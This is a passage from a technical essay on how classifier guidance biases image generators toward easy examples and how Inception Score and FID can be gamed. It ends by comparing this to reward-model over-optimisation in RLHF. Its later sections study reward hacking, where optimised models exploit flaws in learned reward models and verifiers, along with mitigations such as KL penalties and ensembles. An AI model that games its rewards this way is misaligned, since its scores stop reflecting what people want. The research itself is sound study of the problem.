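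On CIFAR-10, five such corrections improved the FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections no longer helped consistently. A second network, which learned the gradient of the log-density directly, did slightly better than the robust classifier, reaching 3.45 with one correction and 3.37 with eleven. Bojan and colleagues' classifier assesses whether a sample is on a good path, not what it depicts, so the experiment supports the claim about stable gradients but provides little evidence about fidelity to a class.

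### The limits of robustness

Adversarial training needs about eight times the usual computation for each update of the weights if finding the worst change takes seven gradient steps. It can also reduce accuracy, as in the husky example, where the robust classifier had to ignore evidence that the ordinary one used correctly.

Robust training protects a classifier only against the kind and size of change used in training. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it a distance of about 44. A classifier trained to withstand worst-case changes that move an image a distance of 1 or 2 has no guarantee on such a noisy image. To guide a diffusion model directly, it would also need robust training on noisy images, or a way to work from predicted clean ones. Even then, the guarantee would apply near the training images but not necessarily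 to the images that strong guidance produces.

Robustness doesn't remove the bias towards easy examples, and it can make the bias worse. Take the two normal distributions again and let an adversary move every number by up to 0.5. The worst change always moves a number towards the other class, so the classes look as if their means were +0.5 and −0.5. The best robust classifier with a linear logit then uses x instead of the correct 2x. It is less confident than it should be, which has two effects on a sampler that draws exactly from the product p(x) C(+|x)^s, where C is the robust classifier's confidence:

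- At s = 1, 26% of the output for class + lies below zero, compared with 16% of the real class. The guidance is too weak near the boundary, and the output is no longer the target conditional distribution.
- At s = 10, the median output is 2.1, compared with 1.78 for a perfect classifier and 1 for the real class. The robust classifier is still somewhat unsure about examples that are already easy, so it keeps pushing them further from the boundary.

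A user who raises the scale to make up for the robust classifier's low confidence therefore trades one distortion for another.

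## How classifier-based quality scores can hide the bias

Researchers usually rank image generators by scores that also come from a classifier. The two most common, the Inception Score and FID, both rely on the Inception network. If a classifier has steered the generator, the bias or error this causes can improve the generator's score.

### What the Inception Score rewards

To compute the Inception Score, a program runs Inception on every generated image x and records C(y|x), its confidence in each class y. The average over all the images, C̄(y), is the overall mix of predicted classes. The score is

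Inception Score = exp( average of KL(C(y|x) ‖ C̄(y)) )

Barratt and Sharma (2018) show in *A Note on the Inception Score* that the score's logarithm equals the entropy of the average prediction, C̄, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, C(y|x). This formula doesn't use real images. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the score lies between 1 and 1,000. It reaches 1,000 if Inception classifies every image with complete confidence and all the classes are equally common. A generator that makes only one image per class can meet both conditions.

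The subtracted term is the conditional entropy that AC-GAN's generator lowers by avoiding ambiguous images, so avoiding them also raises the score. In the collection of huskies and wolves, the class has one bit of entropy, and 0.4 bits remain after seeing the image. With a perfect classifier, the real collection scores 2^0.6, or 1.52. A generator that makes only clear huskies and wolves scores 2, the maximum for two classes, and so does one that repeats a single husky and a single wolf.

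Barratt and Sharma give a more extreme example with two overlapping normal distributions. The generator with the best score would send half its output to plus infinity and half to minus infinity. When the means are +1 and −1, the real data score 1.40, while a generator that produced only −10 and +10 would score almost exactly 2.

### Generated images that score above real ones

In practice, AC-GAN can get a higher Inception Score than real data. *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, by Shu, Bui and Ermon, reports scores of 9.80 for real MNIST digits and 9.94 for AC-GAN's, out of a possible 10. The gap is small, but AC-GAN scored higher even though it never drew a 1 with serifs.

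The effect should be larger for the regrouped digits, where zeros belong equally to both classes. If zeros make up a share q of the output and the classifier is perfect, the Inception Score is 2^(1−q). Real data, with half zeros, score 1.41. An ideal AC-GAN, with the shares of zeros worked out earlier, would score 1.72 at a classifier weight of 1 and 1.87 at a weight of 2. Choosing the weight by Inception Score would therefore select the generator that produces the fewest zeros.

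Image generators now normally get higher Inception Scores than real photographs. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a range of recent ImageNet generators with the same software. Real validation photographs scored 232.2, and the generators in their main comparison all scored between 256.7 and 318.8. Many of these generators use classifier-free guidance, which would be expected to raise the score.

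Exploiting the classifier's errors also raises the score. Barratt and Sharma started from random static and repeatedly changed each pixel by 0.001 to raise Inception's confidence in a chosen class, using the next class for each new image. These images scored 986. When they started from a GAN's output instead, the images scored 900 but looked no more natural than the GAN's originals. A high score therefore doesn't show that a generator is good, since a generator could also get one by making only easy examples or by fooling Inception.

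The score can also stay high despite a severe loss of variety. Liu and Wang (2017), in *Learning Deep Energy Models*, picked 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 at random and copied each one 100 times. The copies scored 11.10, compared with 11.24 for the full training set.

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Cai et al., 2017) argues that the Inception Score mainly measures diversity. In the paper's simulations, the score generally fell as more classes were removed from the output. It may also detect some loss of variety within a CIFAR-10 class such as dogs, because its classifier was trained on ImageNet, which divides dogs into many breeds. But if the classifier's classes match those of the dataset, a generator can lose most of the variety within each class without affecting the score.

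Even the Inception Score failed to penalise one collapsed generator, an AC-GAN variant whose classifier learned only from real images. At full classifier weight, the average similarity within its most uniform class was 0.61, and its Inception Score was 7.41. At a tenth of that weight, the similarity was lower, at 0.35, but so was the score, at 7.19. This is a small difference between two models, so it shows that the score can rank models wrongly but doesn't show how often that happens.

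Small differences in Inception Score between papers are even less informative. Barratt and Sharma scored the same CIFAR-10 photographs with two versions of Inception, whose accuracies were 77.2% and 77.7%, and got scores of 9.74 and 10.85. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* listed a record Inception Score on CIFAR-10 among its contributions, but this is weak evidence that AC-GAN matched its classes well.

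### What FID adds

Unlike the Inception Score, FID also uses real images. The statistics it compares are the mean μ and covariance Σ of the 2,048 features that Inception computes for each image just before its class scores:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It is zero when both match.

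FID detects some of the failures that receive a high Inception Score. The generator that produces only −10 and +10 has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1.41 for the pooled real data, so its FID is about 74. The 500 copied photographs vary in at most 499 independent directions of the feature space, so their covariance can't match that of 50,000 different photographs.

But different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Suppose a feature is −1 for a clear wolf, 0 for a grey shape and +1 for a clear husky. In the real collection, its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.6. A generator that made only animals with values of −0.775 and +0.775, in equal numbers, would have the same mean and variance, and so an FID of zero, even though it made no grey shapes.

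FID also usually pools all the classes, so it is zero for an AC-GAN that separates two overlapping normal distributions at the decision boundary. Computing FID within each class would detect this separation, but it needs many more images.

### Lower FID without better pictures

Inception computes its class scores from the features behind FID, using a single linear layer. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how much FID depends on those classes. They first looked at generated images of faces, for which ImageNet has no class. The areas that affected FID most were usually outside the face, where Inception had detected a "seat belt" or a "bow tie".

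They then tried to lower FID without changing the generator:

1. Generate 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN.
2. Give every image a weight, and adjust the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set.
3. Draw 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities.

The table shows the resulting drop in FID and in the same distance computed with three other networks that were not used in the selection.

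| Images | Inception | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | SwAV, trained without labels | CLIP, trained on captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 66.4% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Cats | 63.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Cars | 62.7% | 33.1% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Places | 72.3% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Dogs | 42.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

A real improvement of 60% should be obvious, but the researchers saw no clear difference. Highly weighted images had visible flaws about as often as images with low weights. The small falls in distance under CLIP could reflect a slight real improvement, perhaps in the mix of images. But CLIP can register visible differences in quality, since its distance differed by about 40% between two sets of images that visibly differed in quality.

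The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN uses an ImageNet classifier inside its discriminator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found many more distortions in its faces than in StyleGAN2's, although the two models had roughly equal FID and recall. StyleGAN2 also scored better on the CLIP-based distance. They suspect that using a classifier during sampling could distort FID in a similar way, but they did not test this. The same worry led Ho and Salimans to try guidance without a separate classifier.

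Despite these results, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or comparing small changes to a model. It is riskier for comparing generators when only one of them has learned from an ImageNet classifier.

### Generators trained on the score itself

Yang and colleagues tested FID more severely by training generators to minimise it. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, too many to process at each training step. They therefore kept running averages of the feature means and covariances over many batches, and computed gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. The lowest FID they reached was 0.72, compared with 1.68 for real validation photographs. The validation photographs don't score zero because FID uses the training photographs as its reference.

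People in the preference study still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator. The researchers also found that the model with the lowest FID didn't make the best-looking images.

To get a broader score, they measured the same kind of distance with six networks and divided each result by the value for real validation photographs. A ratio of 1 is therefore as close to the training set as unseen real photographs are. The table shows one generator, pMF-B, before and after two kinds of training:

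| Network used for scoring | Before | Trained on Inception alone | Trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 2.36 |
| SigLIP | 31.03 | 26.02 | 6.94 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 4.65 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception alone cut the Inception ratio by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on three networks (last column) cut their ratios by factors of 3.5 to 5.9, and the ratios for the other three networks by factors of 2.2 to 2.4. The images had probably improved, but the scores used as training targets exaggerated the improvement.

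For another generator, JiT-B, training on Inception lowered FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised the average of the six ratios from 15.65 to 22.48. The training also turned JiT-B from a multi-step generator into a one-step generator, which could have damaged the images. But training a one-step version on three networks brought the average down to 5.53, so using a single step doesn't explain the whole increase.

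Averaging scores from six networks is a useful replacement for using Inception alone, but the average still relies on means and covariances, as FID does. It is also no longer an independent measure if the generator was trained against some of the six networks. For the generator in the table, the CLIP score alone is better evidence than the average.

### Measures that expose lost coverage

The simplest check is within-class similarity, measured by MS-SSIM. The target should be the value for real images of the same class, rather than one threshold for all classes. This check works well for severe collapse, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where MS-SSIM was 0.61. It would miss a generator that draws clear huskies in many poses but never a grey shape.

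Precision and recall measure realism and coverage separately. A common version draws a sphere around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images. In Yang and colleagues' tests, real validation photographs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. Every generator in the main comparison had higher precision than the photographs, and most had lower recall. For example, pMF-H had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.59.

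Higher precision than real photographs is a warning sign, because it suggests that the generator avoids unusual images. Training pMF-H on three networks moved its scores to 0.77 and 0.68, close to the real values. So a generator can exploit a distance such as FID without narrowing the range of images it produces, unlike one pushed towards high classifier confidence.

Recall can miss the bias towards easy examples because it measures whether the generated images cover a region, not how often they fall there. When a weight of two on the classifier cuts the share of grey shapes among the huskies from 40% to 25%, an ideal precision and recall test still gives a perfect result. Both measures also usually rely on ImageNet features, as FID does.

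*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), by Ravuri and Vinyals, proposes training a new classifier only on generated images, with the requested classes as labels, and measuring its accuracy on real images. If the generated images of a class lack something that matters for classification, accuracy should drop.

Liu and Wang had already run a test of this kind on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on the full training set classified 92.58% of real test images correctly, but one trained on the 500 copied photographs got only 44.96% right. Training on 50,000 images from DCGAN, an early GAN, gave 44.78%, so those images were about as useful for training as 500 real photographs. Training on images from Liu and Wang's own SteinGAN gave 61.09%, although SteinGAN's Inception Score was only 0.13 higher than DCGAN's.

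Ravuri and Vinyals tested BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the time, on ImageNet. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that accuracy dropped by 27.9% when only the classifier's first guess counted and by 41.6% when any of its first five could be right. These figures may be swapped, since allowing five guesses would normally reduce the drop, but the loss was large either way. The test also identified which classes the generator represented badly, and neither the Inception Score nor FID predicted its results.

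Accuracy on this test drops when the training images lack hard examples that a good classifier could get right, such as serifed ones, but not when they lack truly ambiguous ones. The best possible classifier for the huskies and wolves gets 80% right, because it can only guess on the grey shapes. A classifier trained only on clear animals also gets 80%, because any answer it gives for a grey shape is right half the time. Measuring cross-entropy as well would help. If the second classifier gave each grey shape a 0.99 probability of being a husky, its average loss on them would be 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the best classifier.

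### A test protocol

No single score can detect both faults, but a few tests together can. Each test needs a baseline from real images that neither the generator nor the classifier saw in training, and should be run separately for each class.

| Test | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent classifier | Errors specific to the steering classifier | Errors that both classifiers share; missing examples |
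| Share of ambiguous images | Bias towards easy examples | Lost variety among images that are easy for people |
| Recall and within-class similarity | Collapse; whole kinds of image missing | Kinds of image that are present but too rare |
| Training a classifier on the output | Missing or mislabelled examples that matter for classification | Lost variety that doesn't affect the class; by accuracy alone, lost ambiguous images |
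| Sweep over classifier weight | Whether the classifier causes a fault | Faults that are the same at every weight |
| Human labels | False members and fooling images | Missing images; patterns too faint to see |

An independent classifier should differ from the steering classifier in architecture, but different training data and labels probably matter more. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50, which shares Inception's ImageNet labels but not its architecture, still reproduced roughly half of the false improvement. Using the independent classifier to choose settings or discard images would make it part of the steering. If it assigns the requested class to generated images much less often than the steering classifier does, and the gap is wider than on real images, the generator has probably exploited an error. Agreement between the two classifiers doesn't show whether examples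 are missing, because even a perfect classifier would label every clear husky as a husky.

To count ambiguous images, researchers can ask several people to label a mixture of real and generated images without telling them which are which or what class the user requested. The labelers can answer "husky", "wolf", "can't tell" or "neither". The researchers then compare how often labelers disagree or can't tell for real huskies and for generated ones.

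The number of images needed depends on how common ambiguity is. Detecting a fall in the share of ambiguous images from 40% to 25% with 80% probability takes about 150 real and 150 generated images, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If only 1% of real images are ambiguous and the generator reduces that to 0.33%, the test needs about 2,300 of each. It may then be easier to collect known hard cases, such as 1s with serifs, and count how often the generator makes something similar. The ambiguous images should also appear under both labels in the right proportions, since AC-GAN can keep an image but assign it to only one class.

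**Varying the weight.** A sweep repeats these measurements at several classifier weights, including zero if the generator can work without the classifier. A guided diffusion model only needs new samples at each weight, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments, but an AC-GAN needs retraining. It is preferable to retrain several times at each weight, because a single collapsed run could look like an effect of the weight.

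If the steering classifier's confidence rises with the weight but human agreement with the requested label doesn't, the generator is probably exploiting the classifier's errors. If both rise while the share of ambiguous images falls below their share in the real data, the generator is producing too many easy examples. The same sweep can show both problems. If the images lack variety even at weight zero, the cause is something else, such as ordinary GAN collapse, and lowering the weight won't fix it.

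Yang and colleagues asked people which of two images they preferred, which is a good test of visual quality. But people may well prefer a clear husky to a grey shape in the snow, so a preference test can reward the same bias as the Inception Score. Asking people what an image shows avoids this problem, but it still misses patterns too faint for them to notice, which matter if the images will be used to train another classifier.

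## The comparison with over-optimised reward models

Language-model developers face a well-studied version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Over-optimisation begins when the predicted scores keep rising but the answers get worse. A classifier that steers an image generator is also a proxy, and the mathematics is nearly the same. The comparison works well for exploited classifier errors, but less well for the bias towards easy examples, which can occur even when the classifier is right.

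### Variants of Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can separate it from the goal. Most have a counterpart in image generation:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with images |
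|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise | Some top-scoring huskies are ordinary images that the classifier overrates |
| Extremal | Selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Fooling images, far from any training photograph |
| Causal | An intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal | A faint husky texture without a husky |
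| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy | A person alters a photograph to get past a filter |

An image generator has no goals of its own, so the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law applies only when a person is trying to fool the classifier. Despite the name, an adversarial example that a generator finds by following gradients fits the extremal or causal variant better.

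*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of a proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the proxy's error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

None of these variants describes the bias towards easy examples, because they all start from a goal that gives each outcome a value. The target conditional distribution instead specifies how often each image should occur. A collection can therefore contain too many clear pictures of huskies even if each picture's high score is correct.

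### One formula for guidance and reward training

Let p be the distribution of a pretrained generator's output, q the distribution after further training and r(x) the reward for image x. RLHF usually maximises

average of r(x) over q − b KL(q‖p)

where b sets the penalty for moving away from p. A short derivation gives the best q:

1. Write the KL divergence as the average over q of ln[q(x)/p(x)]. The objective is then the average of r(x) − b ln[q(x)/p(x)].
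2. Replace r(x) with b ln exp(r(x)/b), which is the same number. The objective becomes −b times the average of ln[q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/b))].
3. Let Z be the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/b) over all images, and let q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b)/Z. The objective is now b ln Z − b KL(q‖q*).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q*. The optimum is therefore proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/b).

If the reward is r(x) = ln p(y|x), then exp(r(x)/b) is p(y|x)^(1/b), so the optimum is the sharpened distribution with s = 1/b. Setting b = 1 gives exactly the target conditional distribution. Halving b has the same effect on the target as doubling the guidance scale. As b approaches zero, only the images with the highest confidence remain.

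*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same optimum as an application of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/b) as the evidence. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) states the b = 1 result for diffusion models. *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it by training a classifier on labelled examples and fine-tuning a diffusion model on the classifier's log-confidence, with an adjustable weight.

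In the collection of huskies and wolves, a perfect classifier gives these values, in bits:

| Husky generator | Average log-confidence | KL from the whole collection | Objective at b = 1 | Objective at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% clear, 40% grey (faithful) | −0.40 | 0.60 | **−1.00** | −0.70 |
| 75% clear, 25% grey | −0.25 | 0.82 | −1.07 | **−0.66** |
| Clear only | 0 | 1.74 | −1.74 | −0.87 |

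The faithful generator does better at b = 1 because the KL penalty includes an entropy term that favours a spread of images within each class. AC-GAN's objective lacks this term.

The result holds only if the reward is the logarithm of the confidence. If the reward is the confidence itself, setting b = 0.72 gives the right ratio of clear huskies to grey shapes, but 13% of the images generated for "husky" are clear wolves. This is because a clear wolf then gets a reward of zero, only 1 below the maximum, whereas its log-confidence is minus infinity.

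*Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) explains that diffusion models don't represent the probability of a finished image explicitly, so a program can't compute the KL divergence directly. According to *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026), developers usually penalise the divergence at each denoising step instead. The sum of these penalties can't be smaller than the divergence for the finished images, but it can be larger because different sequences of steps can lead to the same image.

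### Gold and proxy reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known measurements of over-optimisation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

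They compared two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods, but in both formulas α sets the early improvement and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial rather than deriving them, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

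Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The amount of divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to damage them. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead.

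Simple noise can't explain the eventual fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each additional point of proxy score brings

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

additional points of gold score on average. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. The fraction is always positive, so the gold score should keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal errors, where the optimised answers no longer resemble the proxy's training data. Fooling images have the same explanation.

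A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would have, but did not improve the gold score at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their experiment also can't measure the gap between the gold model and real human preferences.

### What newer reward-model experiments change

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

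√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K reaches about log M, optimising further can't bring much more improvement, and the remedy is more data. The returns are small, however. By this formula alone, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase the limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The smallest proxy's best gold score fitted √log M (R² = 0.992) only slightly better than log M (0.990). The evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M is much stronger. For the larger proxies, statistical tests also favoured √log M over log M. Each increase in M added new prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of more varied data. They also selected or reweighted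 existing answers instead of training a language model.

Other experiments found the KL penalty more useful than Gao and colleagues did. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty stayed stable at higher learning rates than those used for an entropy reward, which encourages varied output without comparing it to the original model. This makes sense, because an entropy reward amounts to a KL penalty towards a prior that treats every output as equally likely. The paper also reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimised at levels of KL divergence that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 and 6.9 billion. The safe KL budget may therefore differ between models.

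*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the reference model p with the current model, which worked better than keeping the penalty fixed or gradually weakening it. According to the paper, this works because a recent reference keeps the language model close to a region where the reward model is accurate.

### Searching over images with a classifier

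The closest image counterpart to best-of-n sampling is a search over starting noise. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated ImageNet pictures from many random starting points and kept the one to which a classifier gave the highest logit for the requested class. The classifiers were built on DINO or CLIP, two pretrained vision networks. More search raised the Inception Score, but it also greatly reduced the images' variety and eventually led to mode collapse.

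Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" and compare it to reward hacking, another name for exploiting a proxy's flaws. But they attribute it to the classifier scoring each image separately, without accounting for the variety of the whole set. A perfect classifier would do the same. If 40% of a faithful generator's huskies are grey shapes, and we draw n images and keep the one to which a perfect classifier assigns the highest confidence, a grey shape survives only if all n images are grey shapes. This happens with probability 0.4ⁿ. With n = 4, grey shapes fall from 40% of the output to 2.6%, and no false husky appears.

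Search shows the bias particularly clearly because it leaves the generator unchanged and only selects from images the generator could already produce. With a modest number of candidates, this limits how far the search can exploit a classifier's errors, but it doesn't stop it from discarding hard examples.

Local search methods, which test small changes to one starting point or to a partly generated image, lost less variety. They explore fewer alternatives, so they also optimise the classifier's score less thoroughly.

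Ma and colleagues then ran searches with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on 200 varied prompts, with enough compute to generate about 96 candidates per prompt. One search used an aesthetic predictor, which rates an image's appearance, another used CLIPScore, which measures its match to the prompt, and a third used ImageReward, which predicts human preference. A fourth ranked the candidates on all three and used the average rank. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model, graded the results out of 100.

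| Score used for the search | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for appearance slightly worsened the match to the prompt, and vice versa. But Gemini's grade rose in every case, so 96 candidates were not enough to cause over-optimisation by that measure. The test can't show whether variety suffered, because it used one image per prompt.

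### Fine-tuning image models on learned scores

Fine-tuning can go further than search because it changes which images the generator makes. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the text-to-image model Janus-Pro-1B on several rewards separately. One was HPS, which predicts human preference. Another used the object detector Grounding DINO to check whether the requested objects were present.

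The model trained on HPS made brighter, more saturated images. Its HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the detector's score fell, and the run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector instead raised the detector's score, lowered the preference and aesthetic scores, and made the images simpler and more centred on the requested objects. This is much what one would expect from a preference for easy examples, although these rewards also had errors that the model could exploit.

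All the trained models produced bent rackets, extra limbs and merged bodies. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a flaw. HPS scored the image without the flaw higher in 53% of pairs and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, so neither was a useful guide. The figure for ImageReward was 68%, counting ties as half. The researchers then built a reward to detect these flaws, which scored 80%. Adding it to HPS during training raised realism on WISE, a text-to-image benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

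On the same benchmark, WISE, every trained model scored higher than the original model on both realism and overall score, including the one trained on HPS alone. The original scored 0.36 for realism and 0.28 overall. Other scores fell during training, so the improvement was uneven, but the WISE results don't show that training made the models worse overall.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, provide a clearer example of overall harm. They used rewards from a rule-based test to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, either to render legible text or to follow instructions about objects, such as how many to draw. They also measured how varied the images for the same prompt were, and used HPSv3 to predict human preference.

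| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety | Object accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The three columns after "Training" are for the text task, and the last three are for the object task. Without a penalty, the rewarded accuracy rose, but the other two measures fell below the untrained model's. The images also became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

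### Penalties, ensembles and early stopping

In He and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty prevented most of the damage but also slowed the gain in accuracy. The runs had the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty did more than early stopping would have. To find out, one would have to stop the unpenalised run when it reached the penalised run's accuracy and compare the images.

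GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks much higher than the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward do, since a large disagreement suggests that the reward is wrong. It also resets the reference model periodically and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others in the same group. This kept accuracy high with much less damage, but predicted preference on the object task still fell from 9.70 to 9.27. On the text task, training for 1,400 steps instead of 600 raised accuracy to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 to 9.51.

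Combining several rewards helps if they have different flaws. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier improvements, but the images still had saturated colours and distorted objects. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models, where ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, but all members still share some errors. A related approach lowers the reward when the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) does this by replacing the single score with a distribution over possible scores and calculating a corrected reward from it. This can help only where the model's uncertainty reflects its actual errors.

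*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports less reward hacking when the gradients come from a reward model made less sensitive to small changes. Robust classifiers work for much the same reason, which supports the comparison between reward hacking and exploiting a classifier's errors.

Early stopping depends on noticing the damage. For example, *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) shows images from two older fine-tuning methods at their last checkpoint before significant collapse. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) separates semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse. Semantic collapse is usually obvious in a single image, but a gradual loss of hard examples isn't, so training can continue long after the loss begins.

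Optimising a reward doesn't always cause a measurable loss. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a system that learned to choose better starting noise for SDXL-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model. When trained on an aesthetic score, the system kept more than 99% of the original diversity. The paper used three rewards, and training on one didn't lower either of the others on average. It concludes that the method doesn't exploit the quirks of a single reward model. That seems reasonable, but the three rewards could share the same blind spots, as the rewards in Hong and colleagues' test did.

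### Where the comparison breaks down

Suppose someone repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a perfect classifier as both proxy and gold standard. The two scores would always agree, so the experiment would find no over-optimisation. But the images could still drift away from the target conditional distribution:

| s = 1/b | Average confidence in "husky" | Grey shapes | KL of real huskies from the output, in bits |
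|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 25% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.92 |

At s = 0, the request has no effect, so the generator also draws wolves. Raising s to 1 corrects this, and raising it further removes the grey shapes. So the output gets better and then worse while the classifier's confidence keeps rising. The same happens with a flawed reward model, but this classifier makes no errors.

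In Aouad and colleagues' model, the best proxy gives each answer its expected true reward, based on the available comparisons. However hard a developer optimises that proxy, the average true reward equals the average proxy score, so optimisation can't do harm on average. By contrast, optimising against even a perfect classifier can do harm when the goal is to match a distribution.

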